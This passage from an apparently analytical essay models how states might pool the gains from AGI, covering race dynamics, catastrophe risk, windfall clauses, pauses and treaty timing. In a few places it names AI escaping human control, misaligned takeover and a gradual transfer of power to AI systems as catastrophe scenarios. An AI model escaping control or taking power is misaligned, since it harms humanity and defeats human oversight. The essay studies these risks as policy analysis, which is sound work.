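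Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather look for countries that can demand better terms, and suggest India because American AI companies want access to its huge market. Smaller countries might benefit if India negotiated on their behalf, but India would also have reasons to make a deal only for itself. The Stanford memo says it is unclear what leverage countries would have if they lacked anything comparable to India's data or Brazil's energy. For those countries, the form of the share matters as much as its size, because a subscription to someone else's AI, which the supplier can cancel, protects them much less than assets they control.

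### Losses that strike every member

A pool can only move gains from one member to another, so even a pool of every state cannot cover aggregate risk, the risk of a loss that hits all members at once.

The most serious example is the catastrophe of AI escaping human control. If this is equally likely with or without a pool, it doesn't change which of the two a state should prefer, because the pool still helps whenever the catastrophe doesn't happen. But it does affect the choice between building AGI and banning it. Return to the two states of the standard example, and suppose that a catastrophe would leave each with a thousandth of a unit, for a utility of −3. A ban would leave them with their present 10 units and a utility of 1. If d is the probability of catastrophe, building AGI is better than a ban when

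Race: 2(1 − d) − 3d ≥ 1, so d can be at most 20%

Even split: 3.7(1 − d) − 3d ≥ 1, so d can be at most about 40%.

Insurance against losing the race can therefore make states willing to accept a larger risk of the disaster it doesn't cover. A government that felt safe because it had joined a pool would be making a serious mistake. States can protect themselves from that disaster only by making it less likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The institute acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

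Members would share a milder loss if AGI never arrived or yielded little. The pool would have little or nothing to distribute, but members would keep whatever they hadn't already given up for their share. A state that spent 3 of its 10 units on chips for a partner's programme, in return for a tenth of the prize, would be left with 7 units and a worthless claim. It could protect itself by asking for some payment in advance. A joint project could also leave its members with data centres and trained researchers, which Abecassis and colleagues note would still serve national priorities if progress in AI stalled.

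The third possibility is that AGI produces enormous gains but a company keeps them. If the winner's government could collect only a fifth of the 10,000 units, the pool would have 2,000 to divide. Two states with even odds would still benefit from sharing, since each would get 1,000 units instead of a race worth about 45. If the government could collect nothing, perhaps because the company had become more powerful than the state, it could not keep its promise to share.

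Forethought gives some reasons to hope that AI companies won't capture most of the gains. Competition could push down their prices, and turning AI into goods and services requires factories, workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. These reasons are weaker if one company is far ahead and can use AI to replace the workers and build the factories.

Unlike a catastrophe, this outcome leaves something to share, so states could try to bring the company into the pool. Clare and colleagues describe a proposed fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, though they warn that companies may resist giving up profits. Forethought suggests that middle powers buy large stakes when the companies go public, in return for guaranteed access to their models. Such investors would still need the company's home government to allow the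 payments, and by then that government might have little reason to care what they thought.

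## How sharing the prize changes the race

Pooling might make a catastrophe that ruins every member less likely, although it could not compensate them for one. States in a race have a reason to skip safety tests because the winner gets nearly everything. A state that will receive the same share whoever wins gains nothing by finishing first, so it has less reason to skip them. Reducing the chance of catastrophe is a motive to pool apart from insurance, and it applies even to a government that is indifferent to risk.

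### The value of a safer race

Let q be the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe that destroys the prize, and let r be the probability of the same catastrophe under a pool. A state with a chance p of winning the race collects the prize only if it wins and nothing goes wrong, so racing is worth p(1 − q) of the prize on average. A guaranteed share s is worth s(1 − r). A risk-neutral state therefore gains from pooling if

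s > p(1 − q) / (1 − r).

Suppose q is 25% and r is 5%. A state with a 60% chance of winning would accept any share above about 47%, and its rival, with a 40% chance, any share above about 32%. Together they need about 79% of the prize, which leaves about 21% to bargain over. If the pool made no difference to safety, they would need the whole prize.

This surplus is the same at any odds. A state that is 99% likely to win gains little from insurance, but it would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so with these figures it would accept about 78% of the prize. However, a state that far ahead may feel little pressure to hurry, in which case q would be lower and it would gain less from a pool.

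A safer race also lets states disagree more about their chances of winning and still agree to share the prize. Two risk-neutral states could both accept an even split as long as neither put its own chance of winning above about 63%. Without the gain in safety, the limit would be 50%.

States that fear defeat would settle for much less. In the standard example at even odds, if we again assume that a catastrophe would leave each state with a thousandth of a unit (a utility of −3), a race with a 25% risk of catastrophe has an average utility of 0.75. About 9 guaranteed units in the safer pool would match that, compared with 100 units if no catastrophe were possible.

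All of this depends on r being lower than q. *Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AGI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. A pool could plausibly reduce the risk of a takeover by removing the need to rush. It could also make preventive war less likely, because a state that expects a share has less reason to attack a rival that is about to succeed. It would do less about the gradual transfer of power, which ordinary competition could cause long after the first AGI. If a pool instead made governments careless and raised the risk from 5% to 10%, two risk-neutral states would together need nearly 106% of the prize, so no deal would satisfy both.

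### How a second prize weakens the motive to hurry

Suppose two states have even odds of winning, and there is no risk of catastrophe if both are careful. One of them could raise its chance of winning to 60% by skipping safety tests. The table shows how large a risk of catastrophe it would accept to do so, depending on how the winner and loser divide the 10,000 units.

| Winner and loser receive | Added risk a state accepts (logarithmic utility) | Added risk a state accepts (risk-neutral) |
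|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 1 | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| 7,000 and 3,000 | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0% | 0% |

If the loser gets a tenth of the prize, the state with logarithmic utility would accept four-fifths less risk, but the risk-neutral state would behave almost the same. So a modest share for the loser could slow a state that races mainly because it fears ruin. A state that races for gain has a reason to take extra risks until the loser's share is nearly equal to the winner's.

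A state's motive to hurry depends on the difference between its payoff if it wins and its payoff if it loses. Unequal shares do not create this motive if they are fixed in advance, because a state that will get 7,000 units whoever wins has as little reason to hurry as one that will get 5,000. A bonus for the winner restores the motive.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the temptation to cut corners in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. Enmity (e) measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 1 the two are equally bad, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

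If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up would cut its own safety to as little as 1 − e times the leader's in order to win, so the leader stays ahead only if the difference between those two safety levels is no greater than Δ. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%.

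Bova and colleagues added the windfall clause to this model in 2021. Suppose the winner in the same race has promised half its prize to good causes, and both teams consider such a donation only a fifth as bad as a disaster. The promise reduces the effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the winner's safety to 0.45. They also found that teams have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous, for example because more teams are competing. A pool between states would give part of the prize directly to the loser. An equal split would eliminate the gap between winning and losing, so the runner-up would have no reason to undercut the leader's safety.

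### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

The prospect of catastrophe might seem enough to make states careful without a pool. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it isn't, because a rival's mistake would hurt a state as much as its own. In the version of May 2026, two risk-neutral states each decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. The payoffs are

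Leading: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Following: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI if it works safely, and π is the probability that it does. D is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe. I is the cost of deploying AGI, which only the leader pays, and S is the fraction of V that goes to the follower.

A state prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. Both contain the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out and leaves

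(1 − 2S)πV > I.

The size of D has no effect on this choice. Suppose that π is 0.8, D is 10, I is 1 and the follower gets nothing. Each state then wants to lead if V exceeds 1.25. If V is 2, leading is worth −1.4 and following is worth −2, so a rational state deploys AGI even though it expects a loss. Both states would do better if neither deployed, since each would then get 0, but neither can bring that about alone.

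The states' combined gain is πV − 2(1 − π)D − I, which is positive only if V exceeds 6.25. For any V between 1.25 and 6.25, competition therefore leads to a deployment that harms the pair. To remove the distortion, the follower's share has to be large enough to raise the first threshold to the second. That share is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In this case S* is 2 / (1 + 4), or 40%. If V is 2 and the follower gets 40%, leading is worth −2.04 and following is worth −1.36, so neither state wants to go first. If D were 100 instead of 10, S* would be about 49%. S* is always below half, so an equal split is always enough in this model, provided the states expect the winner to share the prize as agreed.

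The catastrophe cancels out only if it is equally likely whoever leads. Suppose each state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first then adds 1 unit to the expected loss from catastrophe, which is enough to offset the cost of deploying. Each state would want to lead at any positive V, and a larger D would make it more eager. An equal split doesn't solve this, because each state still expects both of them to do better if it leads. A pool would need common safety standards and some way for each state to check that the other was following them.

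The model also assumes that the rival is about to deploy anyway. Governments that choose their pace earlier may still be able to reduce the risk together. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines that earlier choice. Two countries each pick a careful or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, but both lose c if either accelerates. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival.

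If one country is careful, the other can raise its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x by accelerating, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the gain is less than c, two careful countries have no reason to change. Two accelerating countries also have no reason to change, because a country that slows down alone still suffers c and is more likely to lose.

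Abraham and colleagues' condition suggests that a pool could prevent a race, though applying it this way is an inference. Suppose A is 10, B is 0, c is 2 and x is 20%. Accelerating against a careful rival gains a country 3 units and loses it 2, so the countries race. If each had promised to give the other 2 units if it won, the gain would drop to 1.8, and two careful countries could stay careful. But a country that expected its rival to accelerate would still accelerate unless the prize were split equally.

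Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which countries earn income from less advanced AI until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the countries have agreed to share it equally. With the same c of 2, a country would still gain by accelerating if doing so raised its income by more than about 0.22 units in each round without AGI. A pool that divided only the final prize could therefore leave countries with a strong commercial reason to race.

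### A calibrated race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), published in November, estimates how much the contest for the prize might matter. It models three AI labs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. In the model, slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later stage less dangerous.

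When the labs race, each spends half of its computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

The difference has two causes. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize, and each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates for the industry. Gan removes the first cause by giving each lab a one-in-three chance of the prize regardless of its speed. The labs then take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%.

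The second column of the table shows how much an extra month of delay must reduce hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Hazard is the risk of catastrophe added up over time, and a hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.

| What drives the labs | Hazard that a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and the shared danger | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
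| The contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 33% |
| The shared danger only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would start at 33%, and removing the contest would close only 39% of the same gap. The order matters because the contest and the labs' undercounting of danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including better odds of the prize. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

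These results describe a scenario whose 75% and 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set how strongly the contest rewards speed to produce that share. The model can therefore show what would explain such a fast race, but not that labs will race that fast. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 44%.

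In Gan's calculations, before any sharing, half of the industry's value at the end of the race depends on winning. If the labs agreed to divide half of that prize equally, a quarter of the value would depend on winning, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 49%. Sharing the rest would lower it to 12%, a larger reduction than from sharing the first half.

The model describes labs, so applying it to states and guaranteed shares is an inference. Its labs are risk-neutral, so a guaranteed third of the prize should affect them the same way as a one-in-three chance of all of it. The differences between states and labs matter more. States compete for security as well as profit, and a government may care about the deaths of its citizens in a way that a lab's market value doesn't reflect. There might also be only two states in the race. In the model, two labs race more slowly than three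 with the same inputs, and the chance of catastrophe with two is 53%.

If the figures did carry over, even a risk-neutral leader would find a pool attractive. If the chance of catastrophe were 75% in a race and 12% in a pool, a state with a 60% chance of winning the race would accept as little as about 17% of the prize. In the milder scenario, where ending the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 10%, the same state would want at least about half.

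### Safety audits without a limit on speed

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

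The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it doesn't require the companies to share what they win. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model, because each lab would gain as much as before by going faster. It could still reduce risk by making labs spend more on safety, but the labs would undo part of the benefit by racing. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. The chance would be about 8% with the same safety effort and no contest.

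A speed limit would work better in the model, but it would be hard to keep because a lab could improve its odds of winning the prize by secretly speeding up while its rivals obeyed. Sharing the prize would remove most of that temptation, so a pool and a speed limit could support each other.

### Free-riding and outsiders

A state that gets half of the prize no matter who builds AGI may prefer to let its partner do the work. In the worked case of two states deciding who should deploy AGI, with an equal split and a V of 10, leading is worth 1 and following is worth 2, because only the leader bears the cost of deployment. Each state would rather wait for the other, even though deployment would benefit both.

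The states can solve this problem by dividing the costs as well as the gains. If each state bore half of I, both would receive 1.5 and neither would mind who went first. Each would also favour deployment only if V was above 6.25, which is when the pair gains from it. Sharing both prize and cost equally therefore aligns each state's interest with the common interest, as long as they agree about the risks.

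Free-riding on safety research is more worrying than free-riding on deployment. Suppose a state could spend 10 units on research that raised the average value of the pool's prize by 16. It would receive only half of that benefit, or 8 units, so it would refuse to fund the research alone. Members could avoid this by funding safety research together. The same weakness appears in Gan's model, where labs without a contest still run twice the risk of labs under a common rule.

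States outside the pool can also free-ride, since they benefit from a slower race without promising anything. Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, under which a windfall clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. No firm then has to concede anything while its rivals stay out, but one holdout can block the agreement.

A pool that leaves out a strong contender could achieve little. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two remain free, those two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. If two states pooled and slowed down while a third raced, they might also lose to it.

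### Racing for a larger share

States could also compete for shares before the agreement starts. Suppose two governments expect to sign a treaty in two years that will divide 10,000 units in proportion to their computing power. A state that raises its fraction of the total by ten percentage points will gain 1,000 units. To a risk-neutral state, that is as valuable as a ten-point increase in its chance of winning all 10,000, so the treaty would shift the race to the years before signing instead of ending it.

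The danger depends on what the treaty measures. A rush to build data centres would waste money and give both sides the means to train more powerful AI, but it wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to deploy an untested system. Shares based on the capabilities of each side's best model would be much worse, because they would reward the haste that the pool is supposed to prevent.

Negotiators could make the shares equal or base them on figures from before the talks began, which no state could still change. A leader might refuse both options if it expected to pull further ahead, so the negotiators might have to accept some competition in return for its signature. They would then need to fix the shares permanently once the treaty began, because members who expected to renegotiate every few years would keep racing to improve their position.

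### Fear of losing can raise or lower effort

The states and labs in most of these models are risk-neutral. Fear of defeat might make real governments either race harder or hold back. Gan points to earlier work with Stergios Skaperdas (1995), in which the effect of risk attitudes on effort depends on liability, meaning who bears the cost of the effort.

In the standard example, suppose a state could raise its odds of winning from 50% to 55% by spending 0.9 units that it would need if it lost. A risk-neutral state would agree, since the better odds are worth about 500 units on average. A state with logarithmic utility would refuse, because losing would leave it with 0.1 units and its average utility would fall from 2 to 1.75.

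Now suppose investors offer to raise the state's odds of winning from 50% to 60%, in return for 6,000 of the 10,000 units if it wins. A risk-neutral state would refuse, because its average payoff would fall from about 5,000 units to 2,400. The state with logarithmic utility would accept, because it cares more about avoiding defeat than about how much it wins. Its average utility would rise from 2 to 2.16.

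AI development partly resembles the second case, because investors pay for much of it now and expect to profit only if it succeeds. Fearful governments that encouraged such investment could race harder than a risk-neutral model predicts. If both states were guaranteed an even split, neither offer would be worth taking.

### A pool or a ban

A pool that makes the race safer still allows its members to build AGI. In the previous section, two states with logarithmic utility preferred an even split to a ban as long as the chance of catastrophe was at most about 40%, assuming a catastrophe has a utility of −3. If human extinction had a utility of −20, the limit would be about 11%, slightly below the 12% chance that remains in Gan's model without the contest. A state that regarded extinction as having no resources at all would reject any risk of it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

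*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for a halt because nobody, including any international body that might run a joint project, knows how to align superintelligence with human values. On this view, a pool would remove the pressure to rush but leave the main technical problem unsolved. The halt could last for decades, delaying the benefits of more advanced AI and requiring the United States to give up its lead. The draft argues that this is worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is only 10%.

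Slowing down may not help so much. *Against racing to AGI* reports the argument that alignment research needs advanced AI systems to study, and perhaps to do some of the work. If so, a long halt would also slow the research meant to make AGI safe. States would then do better to build AGI carefully together, if they could agree on what counts as careful.

Sharing the prize could also make a halt easier to keep, because a state that secretly broke it would have less to win. Roussel and colleagues provide a way to estimate this effect. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing to make AI safe removes the risk, and one state still wins in the end. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

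With two equally capable states and the inputs of the paper's first scenario, a mutual pause is stable if the relative cost is at least about 1.6. This threshold drops to about 0.8 if the loser of a safe race would get 30% as much as the winner. If the winner gave up that 30% from its own prize, keeping 70%, the same calculation gives about 0.3. An equal split would make a mutual pause stable at any relative cost, because a state that broke the pause would add to the danger without gaining a larger share.

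A pool could also follow a ban. The draft treaty suggests that governments might lift the ban once alignment research had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that its methods worked, and a globally monitored development project was in place. That project would need members, budgets and a rule for dividing what it produced. If governments didn't agree on the shares until the ban ended, each would have a reason to prepare for a race in the meantime.

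## When to sign: what is gained and lost by waiting

If two governments put off a pooling agreement, they will learn more about AGI, which should help them write a better treaty. They will also learn more about which of them is likely to build AGI first, and once they know who will win, the winner no longer has a reason to sign. The best time to sign depends on which of these two things they learn faster.

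### Information that can make everyone worse off

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who live on corn. Each has 100 units now and will have either 200 units next year, with 60% probability, or 80 units, with 40% probability. They can trade claims to next year's corn, but they can't store corn or grow more. If one person secretly learned that next year would be good, they could sell their claims to bad-year corn, which they alone knew to be worthless, and buy claims to another 133 units of good-year corn. But if everyone learned it at once, prices would adjust and everyone would be left with the corn they already had. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay well to have it alone.

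The forecast does no harm in this case because identical people have no risks to trade, but it does when one person's good luck is another's bad luck. In the small example of two parties who will hold 100 and 25 units, an equal split gives each a utility of 7.91. If they learn who will get the 100 before they sign, the lucky one refuses to share, and their average utility falls to 7.5. Before the forecast, both would have given up some units to keep it secret until they had signed. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. In the standard example, it would cut the value of each state's position from 5,000 guaranteed units to 100.

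Hirshleifer also found that public information has social value once people can act on it, for example by investing in whatever will pay off. Gaballo and Ordonez model both effects in *The Two Faces of Information*, where information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another. When mutual insurance is the better protection, even free and accurate public information leaves society worse off.

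A government that learned it was behind in AI could disperse its missiles, stockpile chips or look for an ally. But with logarithmic utility, those steps would have to raise the loser's fallback from 1 unit to 2,500 to make racing at even odds as good as pooling with an even split.

### Why the surplus tends to shrink

Forethought offers a proof that states should expect to lose part of the surplus by waiting. Let p be A's chance of winning. Subtracting both states' minimum shares from the 10,000 units of the standard example leaves a surplus of

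S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

First, odds that both states agree on have no predictable drift. If both expected A's chance to rise from 50% to 60% next month, they would already have reason to put it at 60%. News will move the odds, but the average of where they might go is where they are now:

E[p later] = p now.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Next, the surplus is a strictly concave function of p. Its second derivative is

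S″(p) = −16 × (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))),

which is negative at every value of p. A shift toward even odds therefore adds less to the surplus than an equal shift away from them removes.

Jensen's inequality then gives

E[S(p later)] ≤ S(p now).

Suppose the odds are even today and will move to either 90% or 10% within a year, with equal probability. The surplus is 9,800 units now and will be about 6,016 in either case, so waiting is certain to shrink it.

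The result is less obvious if one state is already ahead. Suppose A's chance is 80% and news will move it to either 70% or 90%. The surplus is now about 8,409 units. It would rise by 944 if the gap narrows and fall by 2,392 if the gap widens, so the expected surplus after waiting is about 7,685.

### What waiting costs if the states still sign

If the states wait but still sign a deal, they lose less than the fall in the surplus. When the odds move from even to 90–10, they still have 10,000 units to divide, but the surplus shrinks because the leader now demands more before it will sign. By waiting, each state gives up certainty about its share, since it doesn't know today whether it will be the leader.

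The table shows this loss for two states that start at even odds, wait, and then sign a treaty that gives each its minimum plus half of the surplus. The last column shows the guaranteed amount each would accept today instead of waiting.

| Odds when they sign | Leader's share | Laggard's share | Value of waiting to each state today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 70–30 | 5,308 | 4,692 | 4,990 |
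| 90–10 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99–1 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| Winner known, no deal | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

States lose almost nothing by waiting briefly, but the loss grows steeply as the odds become more extreme. The main danger is waiting too long, because an intelligence explosion could shift the odds from 70–30 to 99–1 before negotiations began.

Another, more direct argument for signing early is that two states could sign today for the average of the shares they might agree on later. These averages add up to the same total, and every risk-averse state prefers a guaranteed average share to the uncertain one. This argument doesn't depend on the surplus, and it holds for any strictly concave utility function.

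### Will the stronger side hold out?

Forethought argues that when the states divide the surplus by a fixed rule, such as half each, the weaker state wants to sign early, even though its luck could turn if it waited. The stronger state has a reason to hold out.

In the 80–20 race, the leader would rather wait and the laggard would rather sign now. If they sign now and share the surplus equally, the leader gets about 5,789 units and the laggard 4,211. If they wait until the leader's chance is either 70% or 90%, the leader will get 5,308 or 6,989 units. The leader values that prospect as much as 6,091 guaranteed units, while the laggard values waiting at only 3,759.

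Forethought's solution is a side payment, in which the laggard offers the leader a larger share for signing now. The leader needs at least 6,091 units to accept and the laggard needs at least 3,759, which leaves about 150 to spare. If the laggard gave up between 302 and 452 units of its share, both states would be better off than if they waited. Neither state has to pay any money today, because the side payment is made by changing the shares set in the treaty.

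The payment works in theory, but the margin is only 1.5% of the prize, and a small disagreement would eliminate it. If the leader is privately sure that its chance will reach 90%, it will demand 6,989 units to sign now, which would leave the laggard with less than it expects to get by waiting.

The leader's wish to wait also depends on the rule for dividing the gains. If shares matched the odds, the leader would get 8,000 units by signing now, or either 7,000 or 9,000 by signing later. It would value the later prospect at about 7,940, so it would prefer to sign now. A leader that insists on terms proportional to its strength therefore has no reason to delay, at least if it is honest about the odds.

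### What the proof assumes

The two states must share an estimate of the odds and revise it rationally. If each is confident that later evidence will support its own estimate, each expects better terms next year. Both must also be risk-averse across the whole range of outcomes. A state that wants only enough resources to deter attack is not risk-averse in this way, and better information could sometimes make a deal with it easier to reach.

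The proof also assumes that the prize is fixed. The states would lose more by waiting than the proof implies if an early treaty slowed a dangerous race, and less if more time helped them find better uses for AGI.

The most doubtful assumption is that a treaty signed today would be as likely to hold as one signed later. Suppose today's treaty would hold with probability h. If the states waited until the odds were 90–10, they would have a probability w of both signing a treaty and keeping it. If either treaty failed, they would be back in the race. With logarithmic utility and the shares in the table, signing now is better only if

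h > 0.98 × w.

Signing a treaty today that has a 60% chance of holding is worse than waiting a year for a 70% chance of a working treaty. Better verification methods could easily raise the chance by that much. But the estimated chance of a working treaty next year must also account for the risk that the leader pulls so far ahead that it never signs.

### Behind a thin veil

Early agreements resemble a thought experiment about justice in which people choose a society's rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will hold in it. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people who maximise expected utility would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that people behind the veil would instead make the worst-off position as good as possible.

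At even odds, both approaches recommend dividing the 10,000 units equally. They can disagree if an equal division wastes many of the units. Suppose equal shares required so much inspection that each state got only 1,200 units, while a split of 9,000 and 1,000 wasted nothing. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the unequal split because its average utility is 3.48, compared with 3.08 for equal shares. Rawls's reasoning favours equal shares because the worse-off state gets 1,200 units instead of 1,000.

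Forethought compares early deals to choices made behind a veil of ignorance but acknowledges that the ignorance is only partial. The US government knows which country it represents and that American models are ahead. If the odds are 90–10, people behind a complete veil would still choose equal shares, but Nash's bargaining rule gives the leader about 8,850 units. The leader can also reject a deal and race, an option that people behind the veil don't have. The comparison is therefore close only while the odds are near even, and it covers only the states negotiating the deal.

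Harsanyi's result involves adding up the parties' utilities, which means comparing one party's gains with another's. Philosophers dispute whether the result supports such comparisons or just assumes them. Two states can agree to a pool without settling this dispute, because each only has to judge that it does better by its own standards.

Forethought separately argues that early deals are better from an impartial point of view, because deals made near even odds leave power less concentrated. A single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone. If there were two independent systems, people could compare them, and the two sides could trade concessions on what each cares about most. Someone unsure which values are right should prefer two systems to staking the whole future on one set of values. The argument is weaker if both systems are autocracies or if their rivalry leads to war.

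### Signing before anyone understands the terms

Forethought distinguishes the regret that can follow any insurance contract from a mistake in the original reasoning. A state that wins the race and has to hand over half of its gains may wish it had never signed, although signing was sensible at the time. But a state has made a mistake if it gave away its claim to resources in space because nobody in its government had thought about what they could be used for.

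When Russia privatised in the 1990s, the government gave every citizen vouchers that represented a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country offered cash today for its share of an AGI pool could be in a similar position. The officials who sign may also not share their successors' values, and they may be relying on AI advice that they don't fully understand.

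The earlier table suggests how much better a later treaty would have to be. If the odds moved from even to 90–10 while the states waited, each state's share would have to be worth about 9% more to it under the later treaty, for example because negotiators chose better assets to divide. If the odds moved to 99–1, the share would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much.

MacAskill has proposed a convention meant to take place when people know enough but nobody has yet won. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once an expert panel, guided by technical benchmarks, judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Delegates would then draft treaties on issues such as new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and resources in space. Other countries could take part if they also verifiably paused. Ideally, the panel would act late enough for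 delegates to get good advice from AI, but early enough for other countries to have some leverage, such as refusing to supply essential equipment.

MacAskill presents the convention as a rough sketch and admits that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever the delegates agreed. The timing is awkward for a pool because everyone might have a good idea of who was going to win by the time the panel acted. The convention would work better if the states had already fixed their shares and used the month to settle the details.

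### Caps, expiry dates and escape clauses

The simplest safeguard is a limit on how much of the future a treaty can commit. For private deals, Forethought mentions a cap of around 10% of a person's eventual resources, and states could adopt a similar cap. Suppose two states at even odds pool a tenth of the prize and divide that tenth equally. The winner ends up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. With logarithmic utility, each state values an even chance of these outcomes as much as 2,179 guaranteed units, over twenty times the value of racing without a pool. Even a 1% pool would raise the value to each state from 100 units to about 700.

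A cap therefore provides much of the insurance and limits the damage from an unwise treaty. But it leaves most of the prize to the winner, so a state that races for gain would still have nearly as much reason to hurry.

An expiry date also limits the damage. A first treaty might cover only resources that states could use within 20 years, and leave the rest for later talks. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty had a comparable provision for review after 30 years. But one side might be far stronger when the first treaty expires and demand better terms, and competition to become the stronger side could make the treaty collapse early. The old shares could instead continue unless both sides agreed to change them. That would preserve the insurance, but either state could then block the correction of a mistake that favoured it.

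Voiding clauses would cancel a treaty that turned out to be based on a serious error. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though poor judgment alone is rarely enough. Forethought suggests that the parties could name a future AI model to decide whether their deal had been badly conceived, given what they could have known at the time. However, the winner would always have an incentive to call the treaty an error. If the winner had a 10% chance of escaping on false grounds, an even split would be worth about 3,380 units to each state instead of 5,000. The value of a voiding clause therefore depends on its judge, and a clause whose judge the winner controlled would be worse than no clause.

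The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested that if the parties trust some future process to cancel a bad deal, they could also let it work out the whole deal. They would agree now only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people to apply them fairly later. Cotton-Barratt suspects that wise agreements would look quite different from anything proposed so far. This approach avoids committing states to terms about assets that nobody understands yet, but a principle such as "both sides should benefit fairly" would give the loser little protection if the winner decided what was fair.

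A workable compromise is to fix each state's percentage share now, while neither knows which will need protection, and leave open what the shares are percentages of. The treaty would still need an interpreter that neither state controlled.

### How open are the odds today?

The United States has led for years, but by a varying margin. According to Epoch AI, a research group, every model at the frontier from 2023 until about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

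During 2026 the AI gap between the US and China seemed to be closing. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a different measure, by Bloomberg Intelligence, which had fallen from 10–15% over the previous year to 6% in June. As late as October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

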